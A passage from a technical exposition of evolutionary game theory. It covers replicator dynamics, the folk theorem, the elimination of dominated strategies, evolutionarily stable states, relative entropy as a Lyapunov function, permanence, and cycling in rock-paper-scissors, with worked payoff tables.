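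If a trajectory from an interior state converges, its limit z is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose z is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some type i earns more than the average at z, and by continuity it earns at least ε > 0 more than the average in all states close enough to z. The trajectory eventually stays that close, and from then on log xᵢ grows at a rate of at least ε. The share xᵢ would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

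Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If z is not a Nash equilibrium, some type i earns at least ε > 0 more than the average throughout a neighbourhood of z. However small its initial share, type i grows exponentially while the population stays in that neighbourhood, so the population must leave it.

These arguments need little more than the fact that types with higher payoffs grow faster. In *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, Friedman (1991) studies a large class of dynamics in which fitter strategies increase relative to less fit ones. He proves that all Nash equilibria are rest points and all stable rest points are Nash equilibria. He wanted results that did not depend on one particular rule, because people can learn and imitate in many ways.

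All four converses are false. For example, a population of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma is at rest but is not a Nash equilibrium. The even split of Hawks and Doves in the food example is asymptotically stable but is not a strict Nash equilibrium.

The slow two-type takeover with b = d, where dx/dt = x²(1 − x), disproves the other two converses. When everyone is of type 2, a rare individual of type 1 earns the same as the rest, so x = 0 is a Nash equilibrium. But x rises from every value strictly between 0 and 1, so this equilibrium is unstable and no interior trajectory converges to it.

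The threshold of 3/4 in the stag hunt is a less delicate example of an unstable Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium that is not the limit of any interior trajectory must be a boundary state with an invasion eigenvalue of zero. An interior rest point is the limit of the trajectory that stays there, and a boundary rest point whose invasion eigenvalues are all negative attracts at least some interior trajectories.

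### Dominated types disappear

The results so far concern rest points, but a population need not converge to one. With three types, it can cycle forever. Some types are certain to disappear even if the population never converges.

Type j strictly dominates type i if it earns more in every population state. Since payoffs are linear, one only has to check that aⱼₖ > aᵢₖ in every column k. Let ε be the smallest of these differences. The log of xᵢ/xⱼ then falls at a rate of at least ε, and because xⱼ never exceeds 1,

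xᵢ(t) ≤ [xᵢ(0)/xⱼ(0)] × exp(−εt).

A mixture can dominate a type that no single type dominates. Suppose that a mixed strategy p earns at least ε more than type i in every state. Replace log xⱼ by the average of the logs with weights pₖ:

w = log xᵢ − (p₁ log x₁ + … + pₙ log xₙ).

When one differentiates w, the average payoff cancels because the weights sum to 1, which leaves

dw/dt = (Ax)ᵢ − p·Ax ≤ −ε.

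Logs of shares are never positive, so log xᵢ ≤ w. Since w tends to minus infinity, type i disappears. Viossat credits this theorem to Akin, who proved it in 1980.

The next game shows that a dominated type may grow at first.

| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Payoff to type 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Payoff to type 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An even mixture of types 1 and 2 always earns 3, and type 3 always earns 2, so the ratio x₃/√(x₁x₂) shrinks exactly as exp(−t). If the population starts with 98% type 1 and 1% each of types 2 and 3, type 3 at first earns well above the average, because type 1 earns almost nothing against itself, and type 3's share roughly doubles. Type 2 grows even faster and raises the average payoff, and after five units of time type 3 is down to 0.03%.

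Type 3 is eliminated only if both types in the mixture that dominates it are present. Without type 2, types 1 and 3 coexist, and type 3 makes up two thirds of the population. The invasion eigenvalue of type 2 in that state is 2, so even a few individuals of type 2 are enough to begin the elimination of type 3.

Once dominated types are removed from the game, others may become dominated, and these disappear too. Suppose that p earns at least ε more than type i in this smaller game. The shares of the eliminated types tend to zero, so after some time T they are too small to reduce the difference below ε/2. From then on w falls at a rate of at least ε/2, and type i disappears. One can repeat the argument until no dominated type is left. If only one type remains, it takes over from every interior state, whereas the local condition guarantees this only from nearby states.

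The elimination can take a roundabout course, as in this game.

| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff to type 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Payoff to type 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Type 1 strictly dominates type 3, and without type 3 it also dominates type 2. But type 2 does well while it can exploit type 3. If type 3 starts at 90% and the others at 5% each, type 2 reaches two thirds of the population after about 1.7 units of time. By then type 3 has fallen to a quarter, which is low enough for type 1 to start gaining on type 2 and eventually take over.

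A dominated type is guaranteed to die out only if the domination is strict. Suppose that type 1 earns 1 against everyone, type 2 earns 0 against type 3 and 1 against the others, and type 3 earns 0 against everyone. Type 1 does better than type 2 only against type 3, so its average advantage equals type 3's share of the population, which shrinks quickly towards zero. If all three types start with equal shares, type 2 ends up with 39% of the population.

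The theorem also depends on continuous time. In a model with separate generations, each type's share is multiplied by C plus its payoff and divided by C plus the average payoff, where C is a background payoff common to all. The types in the first table of this subsection provide an example when they face outside opponents who are all of type 1 in one generation and all of type 2 in the next. With C = 1, and leaving out the common divisor, the shares of types 1 and 2 are each multiplied by 1 and 7 in alternation, or by 7 over two generations. Type 3's share is multiplied by 3 each time, or by 9 over two generations, so type 3 gains even though the mixture that dominates it earns more in every generation. With C = 3 the products are 27 and 25, and type 3 loses. Viossat shows that the theorem holds for any given game if C is large enough. A type dominated by a single other type disappears whatever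 the value of C.

The theorem also depends on how people copy. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, point out that under the replicator equation a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate, however rare or common it is. If people instead meet several others before choosing whom to imitate, rare strategies can get more attention than their frequency warrants. When two strategies always earn the same, this advantage to the rarer one can drive both shares to one half. A small penalty on one of them then makes it strictly dominated but moves the stable state only slightly, so it survives. The simplest rules of this kind keep people switching even when all payoffs are equal. Mertikopoulos and Viossat find that dominated strategies can also survive when people compare payoffs directly, but only in games where the population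 keeps fluctuating.

### Hawks, Doves and bourgeois

The quantity w is also useful when the dominated strategy is a mixture. In Viossat's game with six rest points, type 3 strictly dominates the even mixture of types 1 and 2. The same calculation shows that x₁x₂ tends to zero, so types 1 and 2 can't both persist, although neither is dominated. Viossat deduces that every interior trajectory converges to one of the five Nash equilibria.

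A similar argument works for an extension of the hawk-dove game, even though the domination there is not strict. Let one of the two animals in each contest be the owner of the prize and the other an intruder, with equal chances of either role. A third type, bourgeois, behaves like a Hawk as owner and like a Dove as intruder. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 8, as before, the payoffs are

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a bourgeois |
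|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Payoff to a bourgeois | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A Bourgeois player that meets a Hawk fights half the time, with an expected payoff of −3, and retreats half the time, with a payoff of 0. Two Bourgeois players never fight, because one is always the intruder and retreats.

The bourgeois vertex satisfies the local condition for fixation because 1 is the largest entry in the last column. Rare Hawks decline at rate 1.5 and rare Doves at rate 0.5.

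Without bourgeois, the population settles at one quarter Hawks and three quarters Doves, where everyone earns 0.75. A rare bourgeois would also earn −1.5 × ¼ + 1.5 × ¾ = 0.75. Its invasion eigenvalue is therefore zero, so the mixture is a Nash equilibrium, but the linear calculation does not determine whether bourgeois can invade.

Let H, D and B be the three shares. Against Hawks and Doves, a bourgeois earns exactly the average of what a Hawk and a Dove earn. Against another bourgeois it earns 1, while a Hawk and a Dove average 0. Therefore

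d/dt [log B − (log H + log D)/2] = B.

The right-hand side is positive in every interior state, so the quantity in brackets always rises. If it rises without limit, HD must tend to zero, because B cannot exceed 1. If it stays bounded, the integral of B over all time is finite, so B tends to zero. HD must then tend to zero too, since otherwise the quantity would fall to minus infinity.

Either way the population approaches the two sides of the triangle where Hawks or Doves are missing. On both sides bourgeois beats the other type, so the population can only converge to a vertex. The Hawk and Dove vertices are not Nash equilibria, so the folk theorem excludes them as limits, and bourgeois takes over from every interior state.

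The hawk-dove mixture is therefore unstable, but the invasion is slow at first. Near the mixture, the bourgeois share B grows at a rate close to B², so it takes roughly 100 units of time to become common from a start of 1%, and roughly 1,000 from 0.1%. If the invasion eigenvalue were positive, a tenfold smaller start would only add a fixed delay.

The takeover also depends on which types are available. An animal that can tell owner from intruder has four pure strategies, and Kohli and Haslam (2016), in *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, study a four-strategy version. The strategy missing from the table is the reverse of bourgeois: retreat as owner and escalate as intruder. It earns the same as bourgeois against Hawks and Doves, and it also earns 1 against its own kind. When the two conventions meet, both animals escalate or neither does, and each can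 expect −1. If R is the share of the reverse type, then

d/dt log(B/R) = 2(B − R).

Whichever convention is more common at the start stays more common. The earlier bracketed quantity now changes at the rate B − R, so by the same argument bourgeois takes over from every interior state with B > R. By symmetry, the reverse type takes over when R > B, so the separatrix is the set of states where the two are equally common.

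## Evolutionarily stable states and proofs of convergence

The folk theorem shows that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, but it doesn't determine whether mixed equilibria are. The hawk-dove mixture and the stag hunt threshold are both mixed Nash equilibria, yet populations return to the mixture and move away from the threshold. An evolutionarily stable state (ESS) satisfies a condition that is stronger than Nash equilibrium, can be checked from the payoffs alone, and guarantees asymptotic stability.

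### Two conditions and an invasion barrier

Suppose that a population is in state p and that a share ε of it is replaced by a group with composition q. The new state is (1 − ε)p + εq. Taylor and Jonker, following Maynard Smith and Price, call p an ESS if, for every q other than p, the newcomers earn less on average than the residents whenever ε is small enough. The residents' advantage is

(1 − ε)(p·Ap − q·Ap) + ε(p·Aq − q·Aq).

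For small ε the first bracket determines the sign unless it is zero, so an ESS has to meet two conditions:

- Equilibrium condition: q·Ap ≤ p·Ap for every q.
- Stability condition: if q·Ap = p·Ap and q ≠ p, then q·Aq < p·Aq.

The equilibrium condition means that p is a Nash equilibrium. If p is strict, every other strategy earns less against p than p does. The stability condition applies only to strategies that earn the same, so every strict equilibrium is an ESS. At a mixed equilibrium, all the types present earn the same, so whether p is an ESS depends on how well it does against invaders compared with how well they do against one another.

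In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 8, the equilibrium mixture is one quarter Hawks. Invaders with a different Hawk share h earn 0.75 against this mixture, the same as the residents do, but against other invaders they earn 4(h − ¼)² less than a resident would. The mixture is therefore an ESS. In the stag hunt, the mixture at the threshold of ¾ is not an ESS, because a group with a different share h of stag hunters earns 4(h − ¾)² more against itself than the residents earn against it.

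The invasion barrier is the population share that invaders must exceed to succeed. Let g = p·Ap − q·Ap be how much less an invader (q) earns than a resident (p) against residents, and let k = q·Aq − p·Aq be how much more it earns against invaders. If k is positive, the barrier is g/(g + k). In the stag hunt, both vertices are ESSs. Hare hunters invading a population of stag hunters have g = 1 and k = 3, so the barrier is one quarter. Stag hunters invading a population of hare hunters have g = 3 and k = 1, so the barrier is three quarters.

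The barrier depends on q, but with finitely many pure strategies one neighbourhood of p works for all invaders. In the mixed population, residents earn more than invaders exactly when they earn more than the population average. A state p is therefore an ESS if and only if

p·Ax > x·Ax for every x ≠ p close enough to p.

This form of the definition leads directly to a proof of convergence.

### Two proofs of stability

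Taylor and Jonker proved that all the eigenvalues at a regular ESS have negative real parts, a property they call strict stability, which implies asymptotic stability. An ESS p is regular if every absent type earns strictly less than the average at p, and ξ·Aξ < 0 for every non-zero disturbance ξ = x − p that involves only the types present. (The entries of ξ sum to zero because shares sum to 1.)

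The eigenvalues for absent types are the invasion eigenvalues, which regularity makes negative. Among the types present, small disturbances follow

dξᵢ/dt = pᵢ[(Aξ)ᵢ − p·Aξ].

Taylor and Jonker measured the size of a disturbance by the sum of ξᵢ²/pᵢ. Under this equation the sum changes at the rate 2ξ·Aξ, which is negative, so every such disturbance dies out.

Almost every ESS is regular, in the sense that a small change in the payoffs can remove any exception. One exception is type 1's vertex in the two-type game with a = c and b > d. It is an ESS because type 2 does as well as type 1 against type 1, but worse than type 1 against type 2. But the invasion eigenvalue there is zero, and the share of type 2 shrinks only like 1/t.

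A year later, Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave a shorter proof that needs no regularity. They used the product of the shares, each raised to its share at the ESS:

P(x) = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ.

On the simplex this product has a single maximum, at x = p. Taking logs and using the replicator equation gives

d/dt log P = Σ pᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax] = p·Ax − x·Ax.

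The right-hand side is the quantity in the definition of an ESS. If p is an ESS, P therefore rises at every state near p except p itself. A population that starts close enough to p stays near it, because leaving would require P to fall, and it can come to rest only at p. Conversely, if P rises at every nearby state other than p, then p is an ESS.

A quantity like P, which moves in one direction along every trajectory, is a Lyapunov function. We can use it to prove convergence without a formula for the trajectories.

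### Relative entropy

Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a fixed p and a population state x it is

D(x) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/xᵢ) = log P(p) − log P(x).

The relative entropy Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/xᵢ) is zero at x = p and positive everywhere else, and it changes at the rate x·Ax − p·Ax. Near p it is approximately half the sum of ξᵢ²/pᵢ, where ξ = x − p, so the two proofs use essentially the same measure of distance.

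In the hawk-dove game, dD/dt = −4(x − ¼)², where x is the share of Hawks. If the population starts with 50% Hawks, D starts at 0.131 and initially falls at a rate of 0.25. If the population lacks a type that is present in p, D is infinite, which fits the fact that the population can never reach p.

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, states that an interior state is an ESS exactly when relative entropy is a local Lyapunov function for it. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, interpret D as the information that the population has "left to learn". In their example, a person who believes a coin is fair gains one bit of information when told that it landed heads. They trace the formula for dD/dt through Harper to earlier work by Akin and by Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund. The interpretation explains why the same function appears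 in statistics, but it adds no new stability result.

### When every type is present at the ESS

An ESS in the interior of the simplex attracts every interior state. All types earn the same against p, so (x − p)·Ap = 0 for every x, and therefore

p·Ax − x·Ax = −(x − p)·A(x − p).

The right-hand side is quadratic in x − p, so doubling the distance from p multiplies it by four without changing its sign. If it is positive at all states near p, other than p itself, it is also positive everywhere else on the simplex. D therefore falls from every other interior state, and the population converges to p.

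It follows that p is the only ESS. For any other state q, the inequality gives p·Aq > q·Aq, so p does better against q than q does against itself, and q isn't even a Nash equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies within a face. An ESS where some types are missing attracts every state in which exactly its own types are present, and no other ESS can lie on that face. It may not attract states that include other types, so a regular ESS is guaranteed to be globally stable only if it is interior. Taylor and Jonker remarked that a regular ESS is globally stable in any game with a payoff matrix, but stag hunting is a regular ESS whose basin is only a quarter of the segment.

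The global result also requires linear payoffs. For nonlinear payoffs, Hofbauer and Sigmund define a local ESS by requiring the inequality only near p, and the same proof shows local convergence. In the groups of three that need two contributors, the mixture with 75% contributors is a local ESS, but contributors die out if their initial share is below 25%.

Checking an interior rest point is a matter of routine algebra. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* gives a test in terms of a symmetric matrix with n − 1 rows and the entries

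bᵢⱼ = −(aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ − aₙᵢ − aᵢₙ − aₙⱼ − aⱼₙ + 2aₙₙ).

A unique interior rest point is an ESS exactly when this matrix is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive.

### A stable rest point that is not an ESS

Every ESS is asymptotically stable, but with three types an asymptotically stable state need not be an ESS. Taylor and Jonker showed this with the following game, where α is a parameter.

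| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Payoff to type 2 | 5 | α | 0 |
| Payoff to type 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Setting the three payoffs equal gives the rest point

p = (17 − 2α, 11, 8 + α)/(36 − α),

which is in the interior when −8 < α < 8.5. For a disturbance ξ = (u, v, −u − v), multiplying out gives

ξ·Aξ = αv² − (u − v)².

This is negative for every non-zero disturbance exactly when α < 0, so p is an ESS only for negative α. The eigenvalues, however, have negative real parts whenever α < 3. Between 0 and 3 the rest point is strictly stable without being an ESS. (Taylor and Jonker also expected a limit cycle just above α = 3, but three-type games cannot have one.)

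When α = 1, the rest point is p = (15, 11, 9)/35, where every type earns 86/35, or about 2.457. If newcomers with composition q = (18, 17, 0)/35 make up a small share ε of the population, the residents' average payoff falls by 0.216ε and the newcomers' by only 0.193ε. The newcomers then earn more on average than the residents, so p is not an ESS.

Of the group's two types, type 1 earns 0.943ε less than before and type 2 earns 0.6ε more. Type 2 therefore grows and type 1 shrinks, and the group loses the composition that gave it an advantage. The population circles around p instead of moving towards q. The eigenvalues are about −0.26 ± 1.07i, so each turn takes 5.9 units of time and reduces a small disturbance to 22% of its size. Relative entropy falls over a full turn but rises during part of it, so it can't be used to prove convergence here.

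Taylor and Jonker concluded that the newcomers could exploit their advantage only by acting together, with type 2 individuals transferring some of their reproductive success to type 1 individuals to keep the ratio at 18:17. An ESS resists even groups that share in this way, whereas a stable state that is not an ESS is safe only as long as individuals reproduce according to their own payoffs.

This makes strict stability the more accurate criterion for the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker still expected biologists to keep using the ESS, partly because it is easier to check and requires no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth. That assumption turned out to matter less than it might have. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, Cressman showed in 1997 that smooth imitation rules under which types with higher payoffs always grow faster have the same linear behaviour at a rest point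 as the replicator equation, up to a change of speed.

Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund found further examples among hypercycles, models of self-copying molecules in which each type helps only the next one in a closed loop. With three types, the interior rest point attracts every interior state for any rates k₁, k₂ and k₃. It is an ESS only if √k₁, √k₂ and √k₃ could be the side lengths of a triangle, so it is not an ESS for rates such as 1, 1 and 9. With four types, it still attracts every interior state but is never an ESS.

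### Groups that cannot break up

A group with composition q cannot break up if each of its members plays the mixed strategy q. Consider a population with α = 1 in which some individuals play the mixed strategy p and the rest play q. If y is the share of q-players, their payoff advantage is 0.022y and

dy/dt = 0.022y²(1 − y).

The q-players take over. They take about 4,650 units of time to grow from 1% to half of the population, because they have almost no advantage while they are rare.

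In 1990 Cressman turned this observation into a theorem, which Hofbauer and Sigmund report. Suppose individuals may play any of a finite list of mixed strategies, and some combination of these strategies averages to p. The state p is strongly stable if, for every such list, the population's average strategy converges to p whenever it starts close enough. Cressman proved that p is an ESS if and only if it is strongly stable, so the ESS corresponds exactly to a form of dynamic stability for populations that may contain mixed strategies as well as pure ones.

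Only the average strategy has to converge, and the shares of the types may depend on the starting point. If a third type that escalates with probability ¼ is added to Hawks and Doves, every population in which a quarter of all actions are Hawk actions is a rest point, and these populations form a segment in the triangle. No point on the segment is an ESS, because selection does not reverse a shift along it. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a generalisation for such cases, the ES set. It is a set of Nash equilibria in which, if an outside strategy does as well against a member as the member does against itself, the member does better against the outside strategy than that strategy does against itself. Every state in an ES set is stable, and the set as a whole is asymptotically stable. If the set contains an interior state, as this segment does, every interior trajectory converges to the set.

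### Symmetric payoffs

The gap between stability and the ESS closes when the payoff matrix is symmetric, so that aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ and both players always receive the same payoff. Game theorists call these partnership games, and they include the genetic model of competing alleles. Symmetry makes the derivative of the average payoff easy to calculate:

d/dt (x·Ax) = 2 Σ xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]².

The right-hand side is twice the variance of payoffs in the population. The average payoff therefore rises until all the types present earn the same, which is a rest point, so cycles are impossible. If there are finitely many rest points, every trajectory converges to one of them, and a longer argument extends the result to games with infinitely many. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that in these games the asymptotically stable states are exactly the ESSs, and these are exactly the strict local maxima of the average payoff.

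A population may converge to a local maximum of average payoff that is well below the global maximum. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) considers three types that earn 3, 2 and 1 against their own kind and nothing against the others. Each vertex is a local maximum. The type with the highest initial payoff takes over, because its share grows relative to both others and its payoff therefore stays the highest. If the initial shares are 15%, 25% and 60%, the payoffs are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6, and type 3 takes over. The average payoff rises from 0.55 to 1, although a population of type 1 would earn 3.

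The population also climbs as steeply as possible, provided that the squared length of a small step ξ from x is measured as the sum of ξᵢ²/xᵢ. This measure gives a change in a rare type's share more weight than the same change in a common type's. The result, which is false for ordinary distances, is known to geneticists as Kimura's maximum principle.

Some games become symmetric after one adds constants to the columns of the matrix, which leaves the motion unchanged. With two types this is always possible. In the hawk-dove game, adding 2 to both payoffs against a Hawk gives

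| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 2 | 1 |

and the average payoff becomes 1 + 2x − 4x², which has its maximum at x = ¼. The actual average is 1 − 4x², which is highest when there are no Hawks. Selection maximises the adjusted average, not what the animals receive.

### When selection maximises the average payoff

Bratus and colleagues study this question for general matrices in their 2026 work on fitness surfaces. The fitness surface is the graph of the average payoff over the simplex. They split A into a symmetric part B = (A + Aᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part C = (A − Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. Since x·Cx is always zero, the surface depends only on B. The population's motion also depends on C, so the average payoff need not increase over time.

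One of their examples is a three-type hypercycle with rates 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35. Its interior rest point is (0.327, 0.280, 0.393), where the average payoff is 0.0981. The average payoff is highest at (0.269, 0.385, 0.346), where it is 0.1010. Every interior trajectory converges to the rest point, so a population that starts at the maximum ends up with a lower average payoff.

To see when the two points coincide, let p be an interior rest point and ξ a disturbance. The average payoff at p + ξ is

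p·Ap + p·Aξ + ξ·Aξ.

The middle term vanishes for every disturbance exactly when Cp = 0, and p can't be a maximum otherwise. If Cp = 0, p is a strict maximum exactly when ξ·Aξ is always negative, which is also the condition for an ESS. Symmetric matrices satisfy Cp = 0 because C is zero. Bratus and colleagues point out that circulant matrices, in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place, also satisfy Cp = 0 when all shares are equal.

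They also state a theorem that every ESS is a strict local maximum of the average payoff, but their proof leaves out the middle term, and the claim isn't true in general. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an ESS where the average payoff is at its lowest, and the hawk-dove mixture is an interior ESS where the average payoff has a nonzero slope. Their own hypercycle is another counterexample, because its rates pass the triangle test and its rest point is therefore evolutionarily stable. The 2017 paper contains the same proposition and incorrectly describes that rest point as not evolutionarily stable. Adding the condition Cp = 0 makes the theorem correct for interior states.

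### Separate generations

An ESS can be unstable when generations do not overlap. Taylor and Jonker showed this in the model with separate generations in which dominated types can survive, with the background payoff C equal to 1. Their example is a cyclic game with three types, where each type earns 1 against one of the others, −1 against the other, and −ε against itself, with ε small and positive. Since ξ·Aξ is −ε times the sum of the squares of ξ, the state with equal shares is an interior ESS. Under the replicator equation, it attracts every interior state. With ε = 0.1, the population spirals inwards, and a small disturbance shrinks by about 30% with each turn of the spiral.

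When generations are separate, the population moves in a straight line each generation and changes direction only between generations. On a nearly circular path, each straight step ends slightly outside the circle. If the inward pull is weak, these errors outweigh it and the population spirals outwards. For ε = 0.1, a small disturbance grows by about 13.5% per generation. Taylor and Jonker found that the state is not strictly stable for any positive ε.

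Smaller steps restore stability. A larger background payoff makes the steps smaller, and the linear calculation gives stability when

C > (1 + ε²)/(2ε).

For ε = 0.1, the background payoff must exceed 5.05. The game then changes the shares so little in each generation that the population follows the continuous trajectory closely enough to spiral inwards.

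## Three or more types: persistence, exclusion and cycles

An interior ESS attracts every interior state, so all the types persist and their shares converge. Many games have no interior ESS. With three or more types, all of them may still persist while their shares fluctuate forever, or the population may approach the boundary of the simplex without any type taking over.

### Games without an interior rest point

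If a game has no interior rest point, every trajectory that starts in the interior approaches the boundary. Hofbauer proved this in 1981, and Sigmund outlines the argument. The payoff lists Ax of all interior states x form a convex set. Since there is no interior rest point, no list in this set has all its entries equal, so a hyperplane separates the set from the line of lists with equal entries. This gives numbers c₁, …, cₙ that sum to 0 and satisfy

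c·Ax > 0 for every interior state x.

Because the numbers sum to 0, the average payoff cancels, and

d/dt (c₁ log x₁ + … + cₙ log xₙ) = c·Ax > 0.

This quantity always rises, so a trajectory cannot keep returning to the neighbourhood of an interior state. Returning would require the quantity to fall back to its old value.

The result is a form of domination, because the positive and negative cᵢ define two mixtures, one of which earns more than the other in every interior state. For example, Viossat's game with six rest points has c = (−½, −½, 1). Akin showed in 1980 that every game has either an interior rest point or a domination of this kind, but never both.

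Near the boundary at least one type is rare, but which type is rare can change over time. Akin and Hofbauer found a four-type game with no interior rest point in which every interior trajectory keeps moving from vertex to vertex, close to the edges that join them. Each type repeatedly becomes extremely rare, but no type's share tends to zero.

### Permanence

The equation is permanent if there is a number δ > 0, the same for all interior starting states, such that each type's share eventually stays above δ. A small random loss then can't wipe out a type once the population has moved away from the boundary.

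Hofbauer and Sigmund give a condition that one can check with finitely many inequalities. The equation is permanent if some interior p satisfies

p·Ab > b·Ab for every rest point b on the boundary.

The difference between the two sides is the average of the invasion eigenvalues at b with weights pᵢ, where types already present contribute zero. The inequality can therefore hold even if some absent types fail to invade, as long as others invade fast enough. An interior ESS satisfies p·Ax > x·Ax at every other state, whereas the condition for permanence requires the inequality only at boundary rest points. The proof again uses the product of the shares raised to the powers pᵢ. Near the boundary this product may fall at times, but it rises on average over time, which drives the population inwards.

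Hypercycles, where each type helps only the next one in a closed loop, satisfy the condition and are therefore permanent at any length. If a type is missing, some type that is present gets no help and earns nothing, so the average payoff at a boundary rest point is zero. The left-hand side of the condition is positive for any interior p, because every type that is present helps another. Hofbauer conjectured that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and according to Sigmund, Amann proved this for four types in 1984.

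Permanence requires an interior rest point but doesn't require it to be stable. In a hypercycle with equal rates, the eigenvalues at this point are, up to a positive factor, the n-th roots of unity other than 1. With five or more types, some of these have positive real parts, so the rest point is unstable although every type persists.

Conversely, a stable interior rest point does not guarantee permanence. Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, gave this example:

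| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Payoff to type 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Payoff to type 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

With equal shares every type earns 2/3, and the eigenvalues at that state are about −0.33 ± 0.47i, so nearby populations spiral into it. But type 1's vertex is a strict Nash equilibrium and has its own basin. The trajectory from type 2's vertex to the rest point with 80% type 1 and 20% type 3 separates the two basins. Zeeman also interpreted the types as chemicals that catalyse one another. The order in which someone adds them then determines whether all three survive or only one.

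### Long-run averages

If the equation is permanent, the average of each share over a long time equals its value at the interior rest point, even if the shares never settle. To prove this, integrate the equation for log xᵢ from 0 to T and divide by T:

[log xᵢ(T) − log xᵢ(0)]/T = (Ax̄)ᵢ − m,

where x̄ is the list of average shares up to time T and m is the average of x·Ax over the same period. Permanence keeps log xᵢ bounded, so the left-hand side tends to zero for every type. In the limit, all types earn the same payoff m against x̄, and all the average shares are positive, which makes x̄ an interior rest point.

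There is only one interior rest point. If there were two, every state on the line through them would also be at rest. That line reaches the boundary, which contradicts permanence. It also follows that the average payoff over time tends to the payoff at the rest point.

The same proof works for any single trajectory that stays away from the boundary, if the game has only one interior rest point. An observer who averages over many cycles can therefore measure a state that the population never approaches. The proof requires linear payoffs, because only then does a type's average payoff equal its payoff against the average shares.

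### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, Paper beats Rock, Scissors beat Paper and Rock beats Scissors. After one adds constants to the columns to make the diagonal zero, the payoffs are

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to Rock | 0 | −a₂ | b₃ |
| Payoff to Paper | b₁ | 0 | −a₃ |
| Payoff to Scissors | −a₁ | b₂ | 0 |

with all the gains bᵢ and losses aᵢ positive. Solving for equal payoffs gives a single interior rest point z, with shares in the proportions

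(b₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₂a₃) : (b₃b₁ + a₁b₃ + a₃a₁) : (b₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₁a₂).

Each type earns D/S at this point, where S is the sum of these nine products and

D = b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃

is the determinant of the matrix. Zeeman proved that the sign of D determines what happens to every interior state other than z:

- If D > 0, the population converges to z.
- If D = 0, it follows a closed orbit around z.
- If D < 0, it spirals outwards towards the edge of the triangle.

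The permanence condition gives the same threshold. The only boundary rest points are the three vertices, where the condition requires p₂b₁ > p₃a₁, p₃b₂ > p₁a₂ and p₁b₃ > p₂a₃. Multiplying the three inequalities gives b₁b₂b₃ > a₁a₂a₃, and suitable weights exist whenever this holds.

If all gains equal b and all losses equal a, z is the state with equal shares, and a short calculation proves the theorem:

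d/dt log(x₁x₂x₃) = (3/2)(b − a) Σ(xᵢ − ⅓)².

The product x₁x₂x₃, which is largest at the centre, rises when b > a, stays constant when b = a, and falls when b < a. For unequal payoffs, Zeeman first moved z to the centre by multiplying the shares by positive constants and rescaling them to sum to 1. This has the same effect on the trajectories as multiplying the columns of the matrix by positive numbers, so the sign of D doesn't change. He then constructed a Lyapunov function that also works for unequal payoffs.

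With losses of 1, the linear rates at the centre are as follows:

| Gain b | D | Time for one turn | Change in a small disturbance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.3 | shrinks to 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 10.9 | none |
| 0.55 | −0.83 | 14.0 | grows 2.9-fold |

When b = 0.55, the equal split is the only Nash equilibrium, but no trajectory that starts at any other interior point converges to it. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that this is the simplest example of a game whose Nash equilibrium does not describe the outcome of the dynamics.

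The outward spiral gets slower as it approaches the edge. Suppose the population spends a time T close to the Rock vertex. Scissors decline at the rate a₁ during this time, so their share shrinks by a factor of exp(a₁T). Paper then takes over, and Scissors have to grow back by about the same factor at the rate b₂ before they can displace it. The stay near Paper therefore lasts about a₁T/b₂. Over a full turn, the length of a stay changes by the factor

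a₁a₂a₃/(b₁b₂b₃),

which exceeds 1 exactly when D < 0.

With losses of 1 and gains of 0.55, the population stays near each type about 1.82 times as long as near the one before. If it spends 10 units of time near Rock, it spends about 18 near Paper, 33 near Scissors and 60 near Rock again. Every share repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, so there is neither fixation nor stable coexistence. The minimum shares soon become unrealistically small. If the next invader makes up a thousandth of the population at one stage, its share at the same stage of the next cycle is on the order of 10⁻¹⁸. In a finite population, some type would die out long before its share fell that low. For example, if Paper disappeared while nearly everyone was Rock, Rock would take over.

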